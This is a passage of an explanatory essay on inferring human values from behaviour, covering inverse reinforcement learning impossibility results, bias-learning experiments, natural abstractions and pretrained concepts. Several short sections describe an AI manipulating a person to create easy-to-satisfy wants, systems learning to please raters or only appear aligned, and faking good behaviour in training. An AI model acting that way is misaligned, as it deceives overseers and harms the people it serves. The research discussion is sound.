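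The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest returns that any policy can earn under $R$, and let $v$ be what the assistant's policy earns. Its regret under $R$ is $M - v$. Under $-R$, the best possible return is $-m$ and the assistant earns $-v$, so its regret is $v - m$. The two regrets add up to

$$(M - v) + (v - m) = M - m,$$

which is the worst regret possible under either reward. At least one of the two must therefore be half of that or more. Choosing the $R$ for which $M - m$ is largest gives the general result: for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst that any policy could suffer under any reward.

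*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates this with a world of two states, only one of which gives a reward. An agent that doesn't know which state gives the reward can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

The bound covers the worst case over all rewards, so it gives a person's ordinary wants no more weight than the exact opposite wants. Anyone designing a kitchen assistant would give the ordinary wants more weight. Everitt and colleagues concluded that researchers should state precisely how the observed signal relates to the true reward. Any such statement is an assumption that researchers cannot confirm from the signal alone.

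### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, are common in machine learning and usually matter little in practice. For example, people can predict the next number in a series well by assuming that simple patterns are more likely, although without that assumption any number could come next. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, would identify the true planner and reward.

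They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program that outputs a planner and a reward needs only a few more instructions to apply one to the other and output the policy. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more instructions to output any of the three degenerate pairs. So these can be only slightly longer than the shortest program for the policy.
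3. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the shortest that any fitting pair can be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for a man's whole policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and that converting a pair into its policy, or a policy into a degenerate pair, adds at most 50. Then any pair that fits his behaviour takes at least 999,950 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,050. If the true pair takes 1,010,000, because it also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes, Occam's razor favours the degenerate pairs. Under a standard simplicity prior, which halves the probability for every extra bit, the true pair would start out at least 2^9,950 times less probable than each degenerate pair.

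Reversing the signs of both halves of the true pair also takes only a few instructions, so the pair and its reverse are about equally complex. Simplicity is therefore barely any help in distinguishing what a person wants from its exact opposite.

### What the proof leaves open

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity and that the reversed pair is about as complex as the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They can't prove this because they define a reasonable pair as one that matches human judgements about rationality, and nobody has formally defined those judgements.

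They give several arguments for the conjecture. One is that a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the indifferent and greedy explanations contain no mistakes and the anti-greedy one treats every action as a mistake.

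People also disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in a 1974 study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Choosing one reasonable pair means settling such disagreements, which cannot be done from the policy alone. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates wants from errors, without finding one.

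These arguments make it likely that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the policy. A pair can be long and still be the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour. If brains contain something like goals and a flawed process for pursuing them, the shortest description of what a person does might use those two parts. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that description too, and would be no shorter. The detail about biases is the best reason to doubt this, because a policy specifies what someone does in each situation but not how much they lose by doing it.

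The argument also depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the true pair while every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only languages in which the conversions above are short, but how short is a matter of intuition. A reversal that adds 10 bits makes the reversed pair about 1,000 times less probable under the usual prior. Yet in a language whose built-in search looks for the lowest cost instead of the highest reward, the reversed pair might be the shorter one. Simplicity could therefore favour one pair because of a programming convention rather than anything about the man.

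The reviews of an earlier draft, which NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, raised related doubts. One reviewer objected that the draft did not justify its assumption that the true pair is complex even given the policy, or show that an important constant was small. The reviewer found the reply on the assumption convincing and raised the score, but still saw little novelty in the no-free-lunch theorem because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without an experiment. This reviewer also pointed out that existing methods perform well even when they recover the wrong reward, which supports using IRL to learn a skill but not to find out what someone wants.

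Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, so Armstrong and Mindermann considered several more practical measures, but none of them solved the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity fails because the indifferent explanation has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others. These counterexamples do not prove that every measure of simplicity must fail.

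### Why more data cannot help

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares the problem with a joke theory of physics in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Because the two theories make the same predictions, Bayes' theorem implies that no experiment can change the ratio of their probabilities from its prior value. In physics this does not matter, because an engineer who believes in the angels will build the same satellite. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make identical predictions while assigning the person different rewards, but a machine that maximises one reward may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other.

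A comment on the post compares coffee with heroin. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want it, or may wish to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. Someone who has never tried heroin may not want it, or may be making a mistake by avoiding it, since after trying it they would behave as though they wanted it. Most people would accept that the coffee drinker is making a mistake but not that the person avoiding heroin is, although behaviour supports both claims equally.

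Asking people what they want only produces more behaviour to interpret. If the man with the cake says he would rather eat fruit, he may be reporting what he wants or trying to sound sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even the order of the questions can change people's judgements of their own values.

The ambiguity is more dangerous when the machine can influence the person it observes. Suppose an advert persuades a man to buy a watch. Either he now wants the watch, or he wants the same things as before and the advert disrupted his planning. Both explanations predict the purchase, but the advert helped him only if the first is true.

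A machine that gives even a small probability to the first account may have reason to manipulate him, because it can choose which new want to create. Suppose that leaving him alone yields a reward of 0.1 a day, judged by his original wants. The machine could instead make him want something easy to achieve, which would yield 1 a day if the new want counts as real and 0.08 if only his original wants count. If the machine assigns a 5 per cent probability to the new want counting, the expected reward from manipulation is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.126 a day, which is more than the reward from leaving him alone.

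Examining a decision-maker's internal workings can sometimes reveal what it wants when its behaviour is ambiguous. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the low odds that he has those cards, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has them. These two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she matches the bet when that chance is high or low.

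This works only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean, and brains have no such labels. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong showed a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences both feed into its actions. If the labels were erased, an observer could swap the two, because they occupy equivalent places in the diagram. He agreed with a questioner that a richer definition of preferences would help, and said that even his loose assumptions about the agent's structure had removed a huge number of possibilities, though not nearly enough.

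### The assumptions that people share

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The practical question is how many of these assumptions a machine needs.

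Standard IRL already relies on a very strong assumption, that people choose rationally or nearly so, but a weaker one can exclude many of the bad explanations. A comment on the post *Reward learning summary* proposes a prior that favours planners that would earn a high average reward if given random reward functions. Its rationale is that evolution is more likely to produce such planners. This makes the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed planners improbable. However, a perfect planner scores highest of all, and one that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the man does will also eat cake every night. To exclude that explanation, the observer has to assume that people make mistakes and then decide which of their actions are mistakes.

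Reasonable people can disagree about whether an action reflects a want or a mistake, even in simple cases. In an interview with Daniel Filan, the researcher Rohin Shah suggested that a machine that sees someone eat cake should not infer that they don't care about their health, since they may have given in to a short-term desire. Filan objected that people can care about living long and still eat some cake, and that the machine would also see them fasten their seat belts. Shah replied that a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that people mind dying in accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. An observer can explain any inconsistency as a want by drawing ever finer distinctions like this.

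Engineers often supply normative assumptions without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter removes a good article. The programmer calls this a bug and fixes it, but is using their own values to judge that the article was good. Relying on their own values usually works because people's values are similar.

Armstrong concluded that unsupervised learning alone could never reveal an agent's preferences, but he hoped that a small set of assumptions would let machines use the large body of existing psychology research on human biases. He suggested that the first 2 per cent of the work might be the hardest and the remaining 98 per cent easy.

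### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a few weak assumptions can separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough by itself, because someone who seems to pursue a goal perfectly could instead want the opposite and always choose the worst action for getting it. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the person's true reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

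The tests used simulated people on random 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated person planned perfectly, and five had a bias: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, planning only a short way ahead, overconfidence and underconfidence. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose by the softmax rule, making twelve in all.

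To represent the planner, Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated steps of a standard planning algorithm. It takes in a map and a reward and gives out a policy. Because the network is differentiable, training can adjust either the planner or the reward to fit the observed behaviour. They used it in two ways:

- **With some known rewards.** They trained the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, froze it, and then searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks.
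- **With no known rewards.** They first trained the planner to imitate a perfect agent in simulated tasks and used it to estimate the rewards. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either a perfect or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then kept it fixed. They also tried an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-perfect choice. They scored each inferred reward by planning perfectly with it and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. The averages below are calculated from their results for each simulated person.

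| Planner used to infer the reward | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learned with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
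| Exact planning, assumes near-perfect choice | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The 3 per cent result confirms the impossibility argument in practice. Without either of the further assumptions, the network found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward was useless. This network even predicted behaviour best, which Steinhardt and Evans had warned a wrong model could do. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72 per cent of the perfect agent's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the network that began near the optimum.

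Learning the planner worked about as well as the better fixed assumption for people who acted without noise, and slightly better for those who acted with it. Its main advantage is that the observer doesn't need to know in advance which kind of person it is watching. Known rewards helped less than Shah had expected. They raised the score from about 76 to 99 per cent for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, but in most other cases they made little difference or lowered the score slightly.

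Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support this only for people who act without noise, for whom exact planning did about 9 points better than the learned planners. For noisy people, exact planning with the wrong assumption did far worse than the learned planners. They did not report results for an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann rationality, which Shah told Filan would do better than the network's version of that assumption. It is therefore unclear whether learning the biases works better than a good standard method.

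The test was also fairly easy. Shah explained that success depended mostly on finding the single most rewarding square, so an inferred reward could be wrong in many other places and still score well. The assumption that someone plans in the same way across tasks is much harder to defend outside a grid, since a person may manage money well but often miss deadlines. We also have no list of a real person's true rewards. Filan suggested a partial substitute from experimental economics, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they are worth twice as much as one to anyone who wants the prize and maximises expected utility. This reveals the reward in a laboratory task, but not what the person wants from a career or a friend.

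Later work has reduced the technical difficulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the planner and trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. One part of the network summarises the task from a few recordings of behaviour, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of any state. The method scores close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. It also works on simulated robot-arm tasks with continuous movement, which the earlier method could not handle, and it can learn from gestures that only point towards a goal. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with enough data it gives the best estimate that the behaviour allows.

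The proof assumes that the training data include the true rewards of the people in them, and that these people behave the same way as those the system later observes. Before training such a system on people who eat cake every evening, someone would have to decide which of them wanted to eat it.

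## The case for adding knowledge learned without supervision

A friend of the man who eats cake every evening could probably guess whether he really wants it, because the friend already knows a lot about people. The methods described so far start with very little of that knowledge. For example, Google's algorithm gave a large reward to a gated road in Nottingham because drivers kept using it. Anyone familiar with drivers would have suspected a mistake in the map.

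These methods start with little information about which rewards are plausible. Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He defines a value by how a person would judge an outcome if they came across it, so people can value things they have never thought about. An observer can't tell from a record of a man's evenings at home how he would feel about moving abroad, and can predict this only from knowledge of other people.

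The methods also have little information about how people make mistakes. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests that people may have built-in priors that connect behaviour with preferences, and that designers could give some of these to a machine. Two examples are that regret is bad and that what people say should mostly agree with what they do. If a man says he prefers fruit and then eats cake, a program with the second assumption would detect a conflict, though it would still need a rule for resolving it.

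### The concepts people use

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that an observer must know which concepts a person is using before it can infer what she values. In their example, a pedestrian waiting to cross a busy road is standing in the bike lane. An observer who assumes that she knows what the lane is for could infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her. But she has left the bike lane out of her *construal*, their term for a person's simplified picture of a situation. People leave details out because their attention is limited.

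Ordinary IRL assumes that a person plans with the true transition probabilities $T$. Rane and colleagues allow her construal to contain different ones, $\tilde T$, and infer these together with her reward $R$ from the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T).$$

Ignoring the construal can reduce a learner's return by up to $\gamma R_{\max} d/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $d$ is the largest difference between $T$ and $\tilde T$ for any one action, summed over the possible next states. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a $d$ of 0.1, this is a reduction of up to 9, and the maximum possible return is 10.

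Rane and colleagues tested the method on simulated walkers in three small grids. Each grid has two goals, a bakery and a fast-food restaurant, and buildings that block the way. Some building squares are unlocked, so a walker who notices them can cut through. In the hardest case, the walker prefers the bakery but doesn't notice the unlocked squares. She can reach the bakery without them in only one of the three grids, so she goes there once and to the restaurant twice. Standard IRL inferred with high confidence that she preferred the restaurant, while the method that also inferred her construal identified her preference correctly. When the walkers did notice the unlocked squares, the two methods did equally well.

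An example with invented numbers shows how one visit can outweigh two. Suppose a walker goes to the goal she prefers 90 per cent of the time when both seem reachable. An observer who assumes that she sees every route will conclude that she is nine times as likely to prefer the restaurant as the bakery. But if she can't see the unlocked squares, only the restaurant seems reachable in two of the grids, and her visits to it in those grids reveal nothing about her tastes. An observer who starts out thinking she is equally likely to see or miss the squares will conclude that she is five times as likely to prefer the bakery as the restaurant.

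People reason in much the same way. When 100 participants watched replays of the same walks, 98 or 99 per cent correctly identified the preferred goal in the three easier cases, and 70 per cent did so in the hard one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the new method's and 0.76 with standard IRL's, although these figures are based on only four cases. The instructions had also told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the unlocked squares, so they didn't have to think of that explanation themselves.

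The program didn't have to come up with it either, because the researchers had coded both construals by hand. Rane and colleagues accept that hand-coding would be inadequate in real settings, which have countless more features. For example, someone who doesn't apply for financial support may not know they are eligible, and a driver who merges into another car may not have seen it. A machine needs many such concepts, and pretraining on text is one way to get them.

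### What a prior is worth

Suppose an observer is choosing among about a billion possible rewards ($2^{30}$) that it considers equally likely. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain, so singling out one reward takes at least 30 answers. If the observer's prior knowledge gives the right reward a probability of 1/32, five answers may be enough, since each well-chosen question can double that probability. People sometimes answer wrongly, which raises both numbers. If the person answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, the observer would need roughly 57 answers in the first case and 10 in the second.

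Children seem to have a very strong prior of this kind. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP interview, Wentworth, an independent researcher, observes that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A million-bit image could take $2^{1,000,000}$ forms, and a learner with no idea which categories were likely would need a label for nearly every one. Babies must therefore already favour certain categories when they hear a new word.

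A prior that speeds up learning can still be wrong. More observation cannot correct it when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as eating cake because you want it and eating it because you gave in to temptation. The choice between them then depends only on the prior, so the prior has to be right as well as informative. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations does not provide such a prior.

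### Containing values and pointing to them

Wentworth proposed in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that unsupervised learning might provide the right prior without anyone designing it. He imagined a computer that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they say and do, so it must contain their values in some form. More generally, any model that predicts the human world well enough must contain human values, because those values affect what it has to predict.

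However, a programmer could not find a person's values in a list of molecules without first knowing which patterns of molecules made them up, and the simulation does not identify those patterns. Wentworth calls identifying them *pointing* to the values, and considers it the hard part. A machine can use something as a goal only if its designers, or its training, can pick that thing out from everything else the machine represents. Better predictions alone do not help, since the simulation already predicts perfectly.

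Similarly, a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains trees but has no variable called "tree". Yet some neural networks trained on images represent trees with a single neuron or a single direction in their internal activity, even though nobody trained them to form the concept. Wentworth concluded that something about trees makes the concept useful to many different predictors, and asked whether the same might be true of human values.

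### Natural abstractions

According to LessWrong's reference page *Natural Abstraction*, the natural abstraction hypothesis says that for most systems, a short summary captures all the information that matters far from the system, and that people's ordinary concepts are such summaries. It also says that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. For example, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair lies, because the effects of a single hair are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. Any other animal or machine that had to avoid the cat would track the same few facts.

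*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept in one model is sure to translate into another. For two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, an exact natural latent $\Lambda$ is a quantity that an observer can work out from either part alone,

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2),$$

and that accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that they are independent once $\Lambda$ is known. The speed of a turning gear is close to this ideal. An observer can estimate it from any patch of the metal, and once they know the speed, the jiggling of atoms in one patch says almost nothing about the atoms in another. Two noisy thermometers in a room have no exact natural latent, because their readings are related but no calculation on one always matches a calculation on the other. Even approximate natural latents do not always exist, so it is an open question whether any particular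 concept, such as what someone wants, has one.

A detailed critique from 2023, *Natural Abstractions*, judges the hypothesis plausible but finds that the theorems do little to support it. None of them shows that different minds will learn the same concepts. The definitions also depend on how an observer divides up a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, but describing them by their midpoint and separation can make it disappear. Many results concern information that survives over unlimited distances, which leaves out information that matters only locally, such as the speed of a gear. Two systems may also hold the same information in forms that no practical computation could translate. In experiments, separate networks often learned similar features but sometimes did not.

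Wentworth suggested that human values could be a natural abstraction, though he accepted that this might seem unlikely because evolution produced them as a pile of rules of thumb. Trees are also complicated products of evolution, and "tree" is still a useful concept. He suggested that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He estimated about a 70 per cent chance that neural networks and similar systems trained to predict would represent human values in a simple way.

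He has since narrowed this claim. He is confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. The narrower claim is still useful because it lets a learner ignore the vast number of possible rewards that depend on individual atoms. But knowing that a man's reward concerns cake and fruit is not enough to infer which of them he wants.

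### How rough labels might select the right concept

The last step of Wentworth's argument combines a pretrained model with labels. Developers collect labels for what people want, which can only measure a proxy, and train a new system on them. If the labels are noisy enough, human values fit them about as well as the process that produced them does. A system trained from scratch would have to learn one concept or the other, but a system built on the pretrained model would already have a simple representation of human values, if the earlier steps are right. Using that representation may be the easiest way to fit the labels, in which case the system would use, in Wentworth's words, "human values as a proxy for our proxy".

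He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working if the model does represent values simply. Multiplying by 70 per cent gives 7 to 14 per cent, and his overall estimate was about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The long-term figure is lower because the first aligned systems would have to help align more powerful successors, and nobody could be sure that the first ones had turned out well. The failure he most expected was a system that had learned to look as though it was doing what people wanted.

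Wentworth nevertheless thought that this approach had a better best case than IRL. If it worked, the system would pursue a basically correct model of human values. IRL can at best produce a utility function that approximates those values, and he doubted that human values are a utility function. If systems design their successors, a small error in the first system could grow into a large one in later systems, so starting from the right concept might matter a great deal.

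A reviewer of the essay found this comparison too favourable. The reviewer argued that IRL could also infer something other than a utility function if researchers knew what form to use, and that Wentworth's approach needs the right form as well. The reviewer added that pretraining can reduce but not eliminate the data needed to learn values, and that someone must still specify how the data relate to the values. Wentworth agreed that his criticism applied only to versions of IRL that learn a utility function, and that one network could do both unsupervised learning and IRL.

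### The labels that observation cannot supply

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong claims that unsupervised learning alone can never reveal preferences. To support this, he describes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is enough to predict what the agent will do in every situation, and *white-box* knowledge also includes the algorithm that produces this behaviour. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds what the parts of the algorithm mean, such as which of them hold beliefs and which hold preferences. Observation can provide the first two levels, but somebody has to judge what the parts mean.

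Simplicity helps an observer choose between algorithms that produce the same behaviour, but not between ways of labelling an algorithm's parts. The simplest labelling might call a wire "preferences" and the rest of the agent "action selection". Armstrong would rule this out by adding judgements that people share, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Each judgement excludes some absurd labellings. Without these judgements, he writes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an AI could have all the world's video feeds and perfect predictions of human behaviour and "still conclude that humans are fully rational".

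A commenter replied that separating preferences from other things helps with prediction. When two hockey teams change ends, someone who knows what each team is trying to do can predict the second period much more simply than someone who has to learn every movement again. If people find the idea of a preference useful for this reason, an AI probably will too. Armstrong answered that people have a built-in theory of mind, which may make the separation simpler for them than for a machine. He considers this a question for experiments. In his optimistic scenario, a machine could tell wants from mistakes after seeing a few labelled examples, such as one showing that anchoring is a bias. In his pessimistic scenario, wants and mistakes are so entangled that even many examples would not be enough.

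Text already contains many of these labels, which makes it less clear what "unsupervised" means. People write that they gave in to temptation, or that they regret what they bought. A model that learns to predict such sentences learns how people distinguish wants from mistakes, without any labels from its developers. But it learns only that people make these judgements, and someone must still decide to treat them as correct. Text also leaves out much of what writers and readers take for granted, so the most widely shared assumptions may appear in it least often.

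Wentworth's proposal is compatible with Armstrong's claim, since it relies on labels for its last step. They differ on how much has to be learned from the labels. If a predictor already has separate concepts of wants and mistakes, a few labels might be enough to pick out the wants. If it mixes the two, the whole distinction would have to come from the labels.

### When the labels point to the rater

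Besides human values, a predictor may contain other concepts that fit the labels, such as whatever a rater will approve of. A good predictor of people will represent what they say about their values, and probably what several different groups say, because it has to predict their words. It may also represent how AI companies collect ratings, because people write about that too. Training could find these concepts as easily as the values themselves, and they fit the ratings better.

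*The Pointers Problem*, another of Wentworth's essays, describes a hypothetical AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some worlds a genocide is taking place, but few of the pictures show it. The person ranks a world low only when they see a mass grave, usually in a picture of a news broadcast. The AI could learn from these rankings that people want genocide kept out of the news. Over-optimised reward models fail in a similar way.

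Wentworth acknowledged that his proposal needs labels good enough to show that they concern human values, but too poor to reveal how the developers produced them. He warned that data meeting both conditions may not exist.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how narrow the range could be. Suppose raters pick the better-looking answer 90 per cent of the time, and in 2 per cent of pairs the better-looking answer is worse for the person. Before training, the system gives the concept "better for the person" a probability of 1/32 and the concept "looks better to the rater" a probability 100 times smaller. Roughly ten comparisons are enough to separate "better for the person" from unrelated concepts. But in those 2 per cent of pairs, a rater who picks the better-looking answer multiplies the odds of "looks better" against "better for the person" by nine, and a rater who picks the other answer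 divides those odds by nine. On average, "looks better" becomes the more probable of the two after about 190 comparisons.

| Starting odds in favour of "better for the person" | Pairs on which the concepts disagree | Comparisons before "looks better" leads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 2% | About 190 |
| 100 to 1 | 10% | About 40 |
| Even | 2% | About 60 |
| Even | 10% | About 13 |

In the last row, the developers would have to stop adding labels almost as soon as they had enough to identify human values. More labels of the same kind make the result worse, because the rater's opinion explains them better than human values do. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on far more comparisons than any number in the table. Wentworth expected most training objectives to be so poor that even a little data would distinguish them from human values. He hoped that developers might find a workable one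 by trial and error, provided that no early failure was irreversible. But trial and error also favours systems that only appear to work, because developers keep the ones that look good to them.

Better labels would widen the range. If raters had tools for checking the facts, what looks better to them would more often be what is better for the person. A stronger prior in favour of values would also help, because the labels would have fewer alternatives to rule out.

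### What the labels are supposed to find

Nobody knows what form human values would take inside a model, so it is hard to check whether the model has learned them. They might be a score for each situation, a set of rules, or something that researchers have no name for. Wentworth was unsure that anyone would recognise them even when looking directly at them.

A commenter on his essay described alternating between binges and fasts because they believed in eating less but also wanted to overeat. A model that predicts this behaviour could represent the alternation as a single want. The commenter identified only with the belief in eating less, but the model's predictions would be equally good whether or not it separated that belief from the desire to overeat.

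*The Pointers Problem* explains why the difficulty goes beyond conflicting desires. People's values concern things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things do not exist. Suppose a woman wants her ancestors' ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied by merely believing that they are. An AI that adopts her picture of the world will make plans around ghosts, while one that uses its own will have no ghosts to make happy. Trees do not cause this problem, because even an alien would notice that they resemble one another and that studying one reveals something about the rest. One reply to the essay proposed that the AI should handle cases like the ghosts in whatever way the woman would endorse, since people already have ways of revising their values when they discover that they were wrong about the world. The AI would then need to learn how she would want to revise her values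 as well as what she wants now.

A very capable AI might also stop using human concepts or replace them with more accurate ones. Wentworth's argument applies to systems that cannot keep track of every detail, because a system that simulated every molecule would not need the concept of a tree. In a reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised to find a thought about electrons inside an AI, but he expected its concepts of actions to differ more from ours, and its concepts of itself to differ most. For example, it might have no notion of "easy to understand", because ease is not part of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. If he is right, an AI is most likely to share our concepts of the natural world, so finding that it shares our concept of a tree is only weak evidence that it shares our concepts of values.

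### How human-like an AI's motivations must be

A system can also represent human values accurately without being motivated by them. It might use that representation only to predict what its trainers will reward. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, considers the worry that current training methods will produce such a system, driven by a mix of strange impulses that happened to earn reward. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that these impulses would lead a more powerful AI to catastrophe.

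Carlsmith agrees that alien motivations would be a serious problem in an AI that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could, and that even slightly flawed human-like motivations might be a problem there. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, which depends mostly on whether it refuses opportunities to go rogue. It can refuse reliably without having human reasons. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those they trained on.

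Adding knowledge learned without supervision would reduce how much labels have to specify. An assistant tidying a desk doesn't need a complete account of the desk owner's values, but it does need to know what she means by "rubbish" and which actions she has not authorised. If it doesn't share some of her concepts, it could treat her handwritten notes as scrap paper and do harm while following her instruction.

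Carlsmith also accepts that alien motivations make it harder for people to predict how an AI will behave in unfamiliar situations, and that his argument does not make it easier to prevent an AI from faking good behaviour in training. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motivations to restrain an AI smarter than people. So human-like concepts would still be valuable, even if safety doesn't strictly require them.

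### Combining pretraining with demonstrations and labels

Prior knowledge enters IRL at a definite place in the mathematics. If $R$ is the reward and $p$ is the behavioural model, then

$$P(R, p \mid D) \propto P(R, p)\,P(D \mid R, p).$$

Pretraining can supply the concepts used to express $R$ and $p$. It can also supply the prior $P(R, p)$, the probability of each combination before the observer has seen this person do anything. The observer then uses the data $D$, which consists of demonstrations, comparisons and labels, to select among the combinations.

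| What the observer needs | What pretraining could supply | What the data must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Common wants, and how common they are | What this person wants |
| Possible mistakes | Typical biases and false beliefs | Which of them affect this person |
| Concepts | Bike lanes, unlocked doors, regret | Which ones this person is using |

The cyclist's habit of taking the flat road on 80 per cent of days fits two explanations equally well: he strongly dislikes the hill, or he mildly dislikes it and wrongly believes that the hilly road takes 15 minutes. An observer with no knowledge of people might never consider the false belief. Suppose pretraining leads the observer to give the false belief a probability of 10 per cent and the strong dislike 90 per cent. Watching more rides will not change these probabilities, but the observer now has a reason to ask the cyclist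 how long he thinks the hilly road takes. If he is 18 times as likely to answer "15 minutes" when he believes it as when he knows the real time, that answer makes the false belief twice as probable as the strong dislike. The observer can then tell him the real time and see which road he takes.

The observer drew both the explanation and the question from its pretraining, but only the cyclist could answer the question. The observer also had to assume that his answer reflected what he believed. It could make that assumption more precise if it had learned from text how people usually answer such questions, but it would still rely on someone's judgement that people generally mean what they say.

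## Tests of what pretrained models know about human values

Experiments with real language models show that some of the knowledge attributed to the cyclist's imaginary observer exists and that a learner can use it. But most of these experiments measure agreement with human raters, because nobody has a record of what people truly want.

### Learning values with less feedback

A household robot scolded for stealing candy should also learn not to steal a bicycle. Whether it does depends on how similarly it represents the two actions. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether a machine learns people's values faster and more safely when it groups actions as people do.

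Their learner predicts the score $\hat y$ of a new action from the scores $y$ of actions it already knows:

$$\hat y = K_*^\top K^{-1} y.$$

The matrix $K$ holds the similarities between the known actions, and $K_*$ holds their similarities to the new one. Suppose two kinds of theft have known scores of −2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and their similarity to each other is 0.5. If the learner gives a third kind of theft a similarity of 0.6 to each, it predicts a score of 0.6 × (−4)/1.5 = −1.6. With a similarity of only 0.1, it predicts −0.27 and has little reason to avoid the action.

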